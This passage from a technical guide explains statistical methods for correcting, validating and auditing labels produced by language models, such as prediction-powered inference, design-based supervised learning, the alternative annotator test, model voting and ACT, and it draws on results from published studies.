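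According to the PPI++ paper, the method always improves on human labels alone, but the proof assumes a large human sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail with small samples, because the weight has to be estimated from the same few human labels, and errors in it can add more error than the machine labels remove. For data that follow a bell curve, the method beats n human labels alone only if the correlation between human and machine labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 human labels and 0.10 for 100. Useful annotators will usually exceed this threshold, but their labels for a rare or vague category may not. Mani and colleagues also found that the usual confidence intervals tend to be too narrow unless the developer estimates the weight on one half of the sample and applies it to the other.

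*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a planning rule in which machine labels reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the share of variation in the human labels that the machine labels explain. In its example, the correlation is 0.80, so R² is 0.64, and about 144 human labels combined with machine labels would give the same precision as 400 human labels alone.

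### Wrong conclusions across 37 text tasks

A much larger study of text found errors similar to the reversal on the sitcom clips, so that reversal may not be just bad luck. For *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, covering topics such as stance, ideology and hate speech. They used 18 models and several prompts for each task to produce 13 million labels.

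Baumann and colleagues then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing how often a label occurred in two groups of texts. One tested whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. They ran every comparison once with human labels and once with each set of machine labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

| Source of labels | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | Found an effect that the human labels did not | Missed an effect | Reversed an effect |
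| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 29% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to comparisons with and without a real effect. Even when GPT-4o correctly detected a real effect and its direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average. High label accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 93%, weighted by class frequency, led to wrong conclusions half the time.

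These are older models, and larger ones did better, so current models may have lower error rates. The measure is also strict, because it counts an effect as missed if the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the machine labels give 0.06, although the two estimates may be almost the same. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold but also occurred far from it. A second set of human labels would change some conclusions too, and Baumann and colleagues did not measure how many.

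Researchers can also get the result they want through their choice of prompt and model. For 94% of the comparisons without an effect in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. For 68% of the real effects, at least one combination reversed the direction. Someone who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the most believable result could produce a false finding without meaning to. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

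### Design-based supervised learning

Baumann and colleagues also compared ways of using human labels to prevent these errors. One was design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. DSL first trains a small helper model on the human sample. The helper predicts the human label from the machine label and other known facts about the item, such as the party that published a manifesto. Each item that a person checked then gets a corrected value:

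corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of being checked

The other items keep their predictions, and the researcher runs the regression on all the values. In the earlier example, people checked 400 of 10,000 clips, so each clip had a 4% chance of being checked and each difference counts 25 times. If the machine label is used as the prediction, correcting for the eight surplus false positives subtracts 8 × 25 = 200 from the 1,200 positives. That leaves 1,000 clips, or 10%, the same estimate as PPI. The helper can improve on this by learning, for example, that the model exaggerates right-wing positions in one party's manifestos.

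On 18 text tasks, Egami and colleagues found that DSL had little bias and that its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Baumann and colleagues found that DSL and a related method, confidence-driven inference, greatly reduced false findings. But both methods missed real effects much more often than simply mixing human and machine labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels alone, the rate of false findings was about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% for uncorrected machine labels or mixtures. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk of error was about 20%, lower than for any method that used the models.

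That last result is surprising, because a good correction should gain something from the machine labels. One possible reason is that Baumann and colleagues split tasks with many categories into 250 yes-or-no questions, some about rare categories, for which machine labels are often too poor to help.

### Keeping the model's probabilities

DSL does better in more recent results. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested it with newer models on three datasets: opinion in news sentences, hate speech and protest events. They also had each model give a probability for every category, and tested whether using those probabilities worked better than using only the most likely label.

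The table gives the typical error of the regression coefficients, in percentage points, for two of the datasets. In each pair, the first figure is based on labels and the second on probabilities. People labelled 300 comments and 450 events.

| Dataset and model | No correction | PPI | DSL | Human labels alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech, GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.86 / 4.62 | 5.99 / 5.78 | 4.86 / 4.81 | 5.23 |
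| Hate speech, Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.51 / 5.16 | 5.67 / 4.84 | 4.81 / 4.66 | 5.23 |
| Hate speech, Qwen3-32B | 3.26 / 3.84 | 6.25 / 5.62 | 4.81 / 4.78 | 5.23 |
| Protest events, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.98 / 3.80 | 5.21 / 4.40 | 4.26 / 4.12 | 5.19 |
| Protest events, Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.47 / 3.46 | 5.34 / 4.38 | 4.26 / 4.09 | 5.19 |
| Protest events, Qwen3-32B | 3.41 / 4.06 | 5.40 / 4.53 | 4.40 / 4.30 | 5.19 |

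PPI with plain labels did worse than the human labels alone in all six rows, though only slightly for protest events. DSL did better than the human labels alone in every row and on the news sentences. These results do not directly contradict Baumann and colleagues, since Wang and Li measured the size of the error rather than whether a result was significant.

The uncorrected estimates had the smallest error in most rows, because correcting with only a few hundred human labels adds noise. But a researcher cannot know beforehand whether correction will help. On the news sentences, for example, DSL reduced the error with Qwen3-32B's probabilities from 16.8 points to 11.3. Uncorrected labels also don't give a reliable confidence interval.

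Using the probabilities gave a lower error than using the labels in only five of nine comparisons without correction, but in all nine with it. In the corrected estimates, the probabilities reduced the error by 3% to 21% for PPI and by 1% to 4% for DSL. DSL gains less because its helper model already corrects some of the problems with the plain labels.

Probabilities help because a label alone doesn't show which answers were close calls. Suppose a model flags 1,000 comments, and half of them have a 95% chance of being hateful and the other half 55%. A quarter of the flags are wrong, so if they are used as plain labels, the human-minus-machine differences have a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.188. If the correct probabilities are used instead, the variance falls by 21%, to 0.148. Real models' probabilities are less exact, but the human sample corrects for that on average.

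With DSL, keeping the model's probabilities rather than only the winning label reduced the number of human labels needed by about 6% to 12% on the news sentences, 7% to 11% on the protest events and at most 6% on hate speech, at the smaller budgets Wang and Li highlight. The model only has to write a few more tokens per item. A developer who stores only the winning label would have to rerun the whole job to get the probabilities later.

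## Testing whether a model can replace a human annotator

Prediction-powered inference corrects a total but leaves wrong labels in the training set. Before training on a model's labels, a developer has to decide whether they are about as good as those of the people the model would replace.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, had to decide whether models could replace human annotators when it built LionGuard 2, a filter for harmful text in Chinese, Malay, some Tamil, and Singlish, a local form of English that borrows from the other languages. Six people and six language models labelled the same sample, and GovTech used a statistical test to choose three of the models to label the training data (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *LionGuard 2*).

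In *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), six trained annotators fluent in Singlish all marked the same sample of only 50 texts for hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed most closely with the annotators' consensus, with Cohen's kappas of 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68 respectively.

All three models then labelled every training text. Tan and colleagues discarded texts without a consensus label, because this gave better results than using the majority label. After further filtering, 26,207 texts remained, 78% of them comments from local forums.

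### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed the test because an accuracy score alone does not show whether another person would have done better. They recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 items. The test has five steps:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person left out.
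2. Give the item to whichever has the higher share. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract the model's share of items from the person's, and test whether the difference is smaller than a margin, ε. The margin allows for the model's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every person, and correct for the number of tests.
5. Count the people the model "beats". It passes if it beats at least half of them.

Step 3 uses a t-test:

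t = (average difference − ε) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences over the n items. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, since experts cost the most.

Step 4 needs the correction because each extra test gives the model another chance to win by luck. The i-th smallest of m p-values must be below (i/m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). With three people, the limits are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027.

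Suppose three skilled annotators and a model label 100 comments as harmful or harmless. With only two labels, the person left out wins an item when all three people agree and the model differs. The model wins when that person disagrees with everyone else, including the model. All other items are ties. If the model contradicts a unanimous panel on 10 comments, each person wins those 10:

| Person left out | Items the person wins | Items the model wins | Difference | t | p-value | Limit |
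| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 8 | 0.02 | −3.05 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 0.04 | −2.75 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | −1.87 | 0.032 | 0.027 |

The model beats A and B, so it passes. It would also have beaten C without the correction.

The model passes even though all three people did better, because the margin of 0.15 covers the difference. With the margin of 0.1 used for crowd workers, it would fail against all three. Calderon and colleagues found that results on real data also depended on the margin, with nearly every model passing at margins above 0.3 and nearly every model failing below 0.05. A developer should therefore choose the margin before seeing the results.

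Chua and colleagues describe comparing the six models by average advantage probability, the share of items a model wins or ties, averaged over the people. In the example it is 0.90. This measure is useful for ranking models, but it leaves out the margin and the significance test, so a model with a high value can still fail.

### What a pass does not show

The test measures agreement with the panel, so it cannot show that the panel is right. Chua and colleagues give the example of "jump down MRT track", which Singaporeans commonly say out of frustration but most filters flag as self-harm. Annotators who did not know the phrase might have flagged it too, and a model that made the same mistake would then have scored higher. Careless annotators are also easier for a model to beat, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with each other.

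A model can also pass the test while missing every example of a rare class. Suppose that 5 of 100 clips contain a threat and three people label all 100 correctly. The lazy labeller from the first section, which marks every clip "no threat", loses to each person on the 5 threat clips and ties on the other 95. The difference is 0.05, so by the test's criterion the labeller beats all three people, even with the crowd-worker margin.

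Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In one of their datasets, 89% of summaries had the top score for factual consistency, so a model that always gave the top score would pass. They correct for this by weighting each item by the inverse frequency of its majority label. With this weighting, the five threats together count as much as the 95 harmless clips, the difference rises to 0.5, and the labeller that marks every clip harmless fails.

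Weighting works only if the sample has enough examples of the rare class. A category found in 4% of texts would appear about twice in a sample of 50. Performance can also vary between labels within one task. All the models that Calderon and colleagues tested on photographs of skin lesions passed for colour features but struggled with shape features. A single result for all six of LionGuard 2's categories could hide a similar difference.

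### Changes in a panel's agreement

A simpler approach is to measure how well a panel of people agrees, replace one person with the model, and measure again. Mohammed, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models*, did this for a dataset of emotional social scenes. Two experts and two non-experts read the titles and descriptions of 1,047 online videos and decided which were worth downloading. Agreement between pairs of people, measured with Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.507 to 0.694 and averaged 0.59.

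Replacing any of the four people with any of the four models lowered the average agreement. Qwen3.6 lowered it least, by 0.04 to 0.11, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered it by 0.27 to 0.33. Adding a model as a fifth member also lowered the average, to 0.54 with Qwen3.6 and 0.38 with GPT-5.2. These figures imply that the average AC1 between Qwen3.6 and the people was 0.46, lower than the AC1 of any human pair, and that the average for GPT-5.2 was 0.05.

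The models were cheap, at $2.52 for GPT-5.2 and $3.70 for Claude, and Qwen3.6 ran on a desktop computer. Mohammed and colleagues wanted a first filter that missed few relevant videos, and the model that could best replace a person was not the best at this. Gemma 4 found 86% of the relevant videos, compared with 57% for Qwen3.6, but it also kept many irrelevant ones, which lowered its agreement with the panel.

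AC1 is also a poor choice for this test because it favours common labels. The published counts suggest that each person kept roughly a quarter of the videos. A labeller that discarded every video would then have an AC1 of about 0.68 with a typical person, so it would probably have raised the panel's agreement.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a more careful version of the alternative annotator test, developed partly by the same researchers. The new test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if agreement falls by no more than a set margin in at least 95% of the samples. The margin is normally 10% of the human disagreement (1 − alpha). Unlike the original test, this one does not need the same people to label every item.

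The lazy labeller would fail this version of the test. Three people who label every clip correctly have an alpha of 1, which leaves no margin. Replacing one of them with the lazy labeller lowers alpha to 0.48.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). Counting each model's best prompt raised this to 95 (47%), though some of the extra passes may be luck. The results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed when labelling the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed when labelling persuasiveness.

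One image dataset also had reference labels, so Omar and colleagues could compare the test's results with accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The margin grows as people disagree more, so the test becomes too easy to pass when they hardly agree. In simulations, random labels began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement in their two audio datasets, both on the quality of synthetic speech, was only 0.01 and 0.05.

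### Story transcripts in Mandarin

Many projects have only two annotators, which is too few to run either test as recommended. They can still compare the model's agreement with each person to the two people's agreement with each other. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts*, did this with 64 stories that children and adults told from pictures. For each transcript, the annotators decided which of 17 story elements were present, such as a character's goal, attempt or outcome.

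The two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.872. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, had an average kappa of 0.794 with them and labelled all 64 stories for ¥0.66, or about nine US cents. A smaller model on a rented graphics processor reached 0.530 and cost ¥50.61, because it ran for 38 hours.

An overall gap of 0.08 looks small, but it varied by element:

| Element | Two people | DeepSeek-R1 and people |
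| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| Outcome | 0.888 | 0.857 |
| Goal | 0.853 | 0.791 |
| Event that starts the episode | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| Attempt | 0.730 | 0.630 |
| Location | 0.905 | 0.559 |

DeepSeek-R1 matched the human annotators on the events that start an episode, which they also found hard, but did worst on location, which they found easy. DeepSeek-V3, an otherwise weaker model, reached 0.826 on location, so a developer could use a different model for that label.

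Zhao and colleagues then had DeepSeek-R1 label all 414 stories in their collection, and people checked every file. This took 24 hours, 65% less than the estimated 69 hours by hand. But the checkers saw the model's answers and spent three minutes on each story instead of ten, so the final labels may contain more of the model's mistakes than labels made from scratch would.

### What voting among models buys

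LionGuard 2 used three models so that one model's mistakes would not go straight into the training data. If three labellers each get 10% of items wrong, independently of each other, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

The gain shrinks if the labellers make the same mistakes. In the table, each labeller still gets 10% of items wrong, but some items mislead all three. The last column gives the error rate if the developer keeps only unanimous labels, as LionGuard 2's filtering appears to have done.

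| Items that mislead all three | Majority labels that are wrong | Unanimous labels that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 4% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| 8% | 8.1% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If errors are independent, keeping only unanimous labels removes nearly every mistake. With 4% shared errors, it discards 17% of the items and barely lowers the error rate among the rest. With 8%, it slightly raises the error rate, because the majority label is usually right on the discarded items.

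Measured overlap between models is high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, about the same as in the table's 4% row. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

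effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For k = 9 models this gives 2.2, for three models 1.7, and for any number of models at most 2.6.

The nine models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 94%. On a second set of sentences, the vote was right on 77.7% and the best model on 84.2%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. These items were unusually ambiguous, and many of the 100 people may have supported some of the "wrong" answers, so the models' errors could overlap less on clearer tasks.

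But models also share errors on questions with definite answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so a panel of the top few models on a test may make many of the same errors.

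*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models supplied only about two effective votes. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker but less similar ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Finding those replacements required human labels.

Voting still helps a developer who does not know which model is best, since it usually does better than an average member of the panel. A developer with enough gold labels to identify the best model may do as well with that model alone, at a third of the cost of using three similarly priced models.

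### How LionGuard 2 scored

LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 77.0% on its own test set, compared with 57.1% for the next best filter. On the Singlish part of RabakBench, the benchmark that Chua and colleagues built, it scored 88.1% against 69.6%. But the three models that labelled its training data also labelled both test sets. As with the Tamil telephone speech, this overlap can inflate LionGuard 2's scores, but not those of the competing filters.

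Even with this advantage, LionGuard 2 scored 40.0% for physical violence on RabakBench, below the 57.7% of OpenAI's filter. On SGHateCheck, a separate set of hate-speech tests, it scored 98.8% in Singlish, against 89.6% for the next best system.

Tan and colleagues also had native speakers write and label 391 test cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, many of them deliberately tricky. The table shows the accuracy of LionGuard 2 and of the only filter that beat it overall. The last row is calculated from the number of unsafe cases.

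| | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LionGuard 2 | 85.5% | 79.5% | 40.7% | 70.6% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 81.2% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 72.6% |
| Always "unsafe" | 83.8% | 83.7% | 66.7% | 79.0% |

None of the six filters tested did better overall than marking every case unsafe, which would be useless in practice. The set also contains no separate Singlish cases, although the people and models had been compared in Singlish.

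The poor result in Tamil probably has little to do with the annotators. The training data contained almost no Tamil, and all the text-representation models that Tan and colleagues tried worked badly in Tamil. Adding training texts that GPT-4o mini had translated into Malay and Tamil lowered the F1 on RabakBench's Tamil texts from 66.5% to 23.1%. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translations lost some of the toxicity, so that the labels copied from the originals no longer fitted the text.

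## Which labels to check by hand, and how many

GovTech suspected that translation had spoiled its Tamil training labels. A native speaker could have tested this by labelling a few hundred of the translated texts. Which texts to choose depends on the purpose of the check. A random check measures the error rate, and most of the labels in it will be right. A targeted check covers the labels most likely to be wrong, to find errors to fix.

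### Sample sizes for a random check

To estimate accuracy to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a developer needs to check about this many labels:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the accuracy the developer expects. For labels that are about 95% accurate and a margin of error of 2 percentage points either way, n is 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02², or about 456. Checking that many labels at 20 cents each costs about $91.

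| Margin | 95% accurate | 90% accurate | 80% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ±1 point | 1,825 | 3,457 | 6,147 |
| ±2 points | 456 | 864 | 1,537 |
| ±3 points | 203 | 384 | 683 |
| ±5 points | 73 | 138 | 246 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. The size of the dataset hardly matters. The 2-point margin would take 436 checks for 10,000 labels and 456 for a million. The formula is only suitable for planning. Once the results are in, the Wilson interval used for the Tamil clips is more reliable, especially when there are few errors.

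If a developer checks a random sample of 300 labels and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). For an error-free sample of n labels, the limit is about 3/n. A single error among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

All of this assumes that the person catches every error. Someone who sees the machine's label may accept a wrong one, and if they miss a third of the errors, the upper limit on the error rate after 300 checks that find no errors is 1.5%. Hiding the machine's label from the checker avoids this problem. Saving the machine's original labels also helps, which the BanglaTurn project did not do.

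### Rare classes

Suppose a model labels 10,000 clips and marks 500 of them positive. A random sample of 400 would contain only about 20 of those positives, enough to estimate precision to within about 13 points either way. The developer can instead stratify the sample by machine label, drawing separately from the positives and the negatives. In this example, people check 200 of each and find that 10% of the positives and 1% of the negatives are wrong.

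| Machine label | Labels | Checked | Found wrong | Labels each check stands for | Estimated wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 500 | 200 | 20 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Negative | 9,500 | 200 | 2 | 47.5 | 95 |

Accuracy is about 98.6%, but recall is only about 83%, because the model found 450 of roughly 545 actual positives. It labeled the other 95 or so as negative, which is an error rate of 1% among its 9,500 negative labels.

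The weights of 2.5 and 47.5 are essential because the sample does not have the same proportions as the dataset. Without them, the developer would calculate an accuracy of 94.5% (22 errors in 400) and a recall of 99% (180 of 182).

The recall figure is still uncertain because it depends on two clips. The Wilson interval for 2 errors in 200 is about 0.3% to 3.6%, or 26 to 339 missed positives, so recall could be anywhere from 57% to 95%. An even split gives a good estimate of precision (85% to 93% here), but for recall it is slightly worse than a plain random sample of 400, which would include about 380 negatives. Checking 1,000 negatives and finding 10 errors would narrow the recall range to 72% to 90%.

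If the developer stored the model's probabilities, people could check more of the negatives with probabilities near the cutoff, where most of the missed positives probably are. They would still need to check some of the confident negatives. Finding no errors in 100 of these only shows that the error rate is probably below 3%, and 3% of 9,000 labels would be 270 missed positives.

### ACT: letting a model choose what people review

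Ranking clips by CLAP score, as in the work on sound labels, is one way to target a check. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, asked a language model which labels looked wrong. Their method, Annotation with Critical Thinking (ACT), has three steps:

1. An MLLM labels every item.
2. A second pass, by the same model or another, receives each item with its label, reasons about it, and estimates the probability that the label is wrong.
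3. People review the most suspect labels until the budget runs out, and correct the wrong ones.

GPT-4o was both the annotator and the critic in the main experiments. Using a different model as the critic usually gave slightly better results. For example, GPT-4o answered 283 of 940 yes-or-no questions about radiology images incorrectly, and people then reviewed the 283 most suspect answers. They found 160 of the errors with GPT-4o as its own critic, and between 149 and 170 with each of five other models. Reviewing 283 answers chosen at random would have found 85.

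Even with GPT-4o's help, 123 wrong answers remained. A student model trained on the reviewed dataset would learn from them, so ACT also changes how training uses the labels.

### Weighting by the chance of review

Suppose a critic flags 1,000 of 10,000 labels as suspect, and people review a random half of those and a random 5% of the other 9,000.

| Group | Labels | Reviewed | Errors found | Chance of review | Estimated errors |
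| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspect | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 50% | 400 |
| Apparently safe | 9,000 | 450 | 9 | 5% | 180 |

The reviewers find that 22% of the labels they check are wrong, but the rate in the whole dataset is 5.8%. Dividing the number of errors found in each group by that group's chance of review, then adding the results, gives the right total. This method, called inverse-probability weighting, also produced the weights of 2.5 and 47.5 in the earlier example. It lets reviewers make most of their corrections among suspect labels while the developer uses the same check to estimate the dataset's error rate.

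If the developer simply replaced the 209 wrong labels with correct ones, the student would still train on the other 371 errors. ACT's training loss tries to compensate for those:

loss for an item = machine-label loss + (human-label loss − machine-label loss) × reviewed / chance of review

Here "reviewed" is 1 if a person reviewed the item and 0 if not. Each of the 9 corrections among the apparently safe labels counts 20 times, so together they stand in for the 171 similar errors nobody reviewed. Averaged over all possible samples, the loss equals the loss on a fully human-labelled dataset, however poor the critic is. Design-based supervised learning, described in the section on short videos, corrects regressions with the same formula.

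This method's weakness is that it gives too much weight to corrections of labels that had almost no chance of review. If a wrong label had a 0.5% chance of being reviewed, its correction counts 200 times, and a few such corrections can dominate training. One version that Lin and colleagues tested made the chance of review proportional to the critic's estimate, which left many labels with chances near zero. On photographs of 196 car models, a student trained this way scored 11.5%, compared with 83.7% for one trained on uncorrected machine labels.

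Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing every label above a suspicion threshold and none below it. All the weights are then 1, so training is stable. But reviewed labels can no longer represent labels that had no chance of review, so the guarantee about the average loss no longer applies. The method is left with a simpler adjustment that counts human labels in full and multiplies the contribution of machine labels by a factor between 0.6 and 1.

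The table gives the students' accuracy with this recommended version. Lin and colleagues had people review a share of the labels equal to GPT-4o's error rate, which would be just enough to fix every error if the critic flagged errors perfectly. The share of errors caught can be calculated from their counts of correct labels that people reviewed.

| Dataset | Human share | Errors caught | All human labels | Machine labels only | ACT | Gap to all human |
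| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 11.5% | about 50% | 88.7% | 81.6% | 88.0% | 0.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 21.8% | about 50% | 93.0% | 82.9% | 89.2% | 3.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 9.6% | 24% | 87.9% | 83.7% | 86.0% | 1.9 |
| Emotion in tweets | 18.0% | 48% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 81.4% | 0.4 |
| Irony in tweets | 33.8% | 39% | 70.2% | 60.7% | 68.2% | 2.0 |
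| Radiology questions | 30.2% | 57% | 67.8% | 61.0% | 67.0% | 0.8 |

Lin and colleagues report slightly smaller gaps, from 0.08 to 3.28 points, because they used whichever of two versions scored better on each dataset. Some of the gaps are also no larger than the variation between runs, which was two to three points on irony.

Still, these results are good given that the critic caught only 24% to 57% of the errors. On all six datasets, adjusting the loss worked better than simply mixing the corrected and uncorrected labels, though the gain was below 0.6 points on three of them. Lin and colleagues tuned the factor for machine labels as well as the learning rate, which gave the adjusted loss more chances to do well.

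Labelling the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images by hand would cost $4,000 at 8 cents each. Lin and colleagues put the cost of ACT at $600, of which $400 pays people to review 10% of the images. Reviewing 11.5%, the share in the table, would cost $461. Running an open model as the critic on rented processors raised the total to $2,500, which removed most of the saving.

A developer with a new dataset does not know the machine's error rate, so they must first check a random sample of labels to set the review budget. Lin and colleagues then advise adding a margin to that budget. Reviewing another 10% of the dataset nearly closed the gap on four of the six datasets, though for CIFAR-10 this almost doubles the human work. A small random check of the labels below the threshold would also show how many errors remain among them.

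### How good the flags are

The share of flagged labels that are wrong varies widely between projects. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical method that flags suspicious test questions from the pattern of models' answers. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the others. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used a cruder rule on cybersecurity questions, flagging any question on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the official one. An automated verifier judged the official answer wrong for only 23.8% of the flagged questions it checked, and right for 65.4%.

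*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) had models flag logic problems for people to relabel. It recommends testing the flags on a small calibration set before relying on them with new data or a new model.

Some flagged items have no single right label. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each. The three researchers, all PhD students, and thirteen language models labelled the texts using the same codebooks. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. The models also disagreed with each other most on the texts that divided the students.

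Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to choose texts for people to review. If the texts are ambiguous, a reviewer who corrects their labels one by one may only replace one defensible reading with another. Finding out what the codebook leaves open, settling it and rerunning the machine labelling is more useful, and the rerun is cheap. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague codebook, agreement rose both among people and between people and models.

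The comparison weakens the usual assumption that the human label is correct whenever a person and a model disagree. It does not show that the models were right, since people and models can make the same misreading.

### When the gold labels are wrong

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, found many errors in established human labels. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with its source. They had four language models label the examples, each with four prompts, and averaged the models' probabilities. Two experts then relabelled every example on which the models disagreed with the original label. The experts saw neither label and settled their differences by discussion.

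| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Lower limit for the full dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

The lower limits come from the Clopper–Pearson interval, which extends the reasoning about 300 clean checks to any number of errors. The lower limit is the error rate at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing at least as many errors as people found, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of containing that many or fewer. For the sample from PAWS, in which 10 of 160 labels were wrong, the interval is about 3% to 11%.

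The original label was right in more than half of the disagreements on three of the four datasets. But in disagreements where the models' average confidence exceeded 95%, more than two-thirds of the original labels were wrong. Correcting the test labels raised the models' measured performance by up to 15%, and removing or reversing suspect training labels improved student models by up to 4%. As with the celebrity photographs, nobody rechecked the labels that the models agreed with, so the true error rates may be higher.

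Gold labels for pictures have similar problems. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied the 50,000 test photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection that people have relabelled twice. Guo relied mainly on the relabelling in which people drew a box around every noticeable object. According to that relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Of the 1,892 photographs that all 66 classifiers Guo analysed got wrong, 61% have a wrong label. Another 26% show several labelled objects, so the classifiers may have named a different one.

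A developer with a gold set could therefore start by rechecking the items that every model gets wrong. This would not clean the whole set, because in ImageNet those photographs contain only about a fifth of the wrong labels. The second relabelling also found an overall error rate of 15.7%, and the two relabellings agreed on whether a label was right for only 86% of the photographs, so even careful rechecking leaves some doubt about which labels are wrong.

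Wrong gold labels change a model's measured score in two ways. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, separate them in a formula. With two classes and a share e of the gold labels wrong, it becomes:

measured agreement = (1 − 2e) × true accuracy + e + effect of shared mistakes

If 10% of the gold labels are wrong and the model's mistakes are unrelated to them, a model that is right 95% of the time will agree with the gold labels on 86% of items. One that is right 90% of the time will agree on 82%, so the gap between the two models shrinks from five points to four. Shared mistakes raise agreement, to 95% for the first model if it is wrong only on items where the gold labels are also wrong. Higher agreement can therefore mean that a model has become more accurate or that it has begun to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

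Cheng and colleagues advise caution when the kappa between model and gold labels is below 0.5, because shared mistakes can then account for much of the difference between two models. They also recommend trained annotators instead of crowd workers for the gold set. In their tests, the trained annotators' agreement with each other was 0.1 to 0.4 higher. Refining the guidelines over several rounds of discussion raised the models' agreement with the gold labels by 0.1 to 0.5 compared with guidelines written in one go.

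### Labels that change between runs, prompts and models

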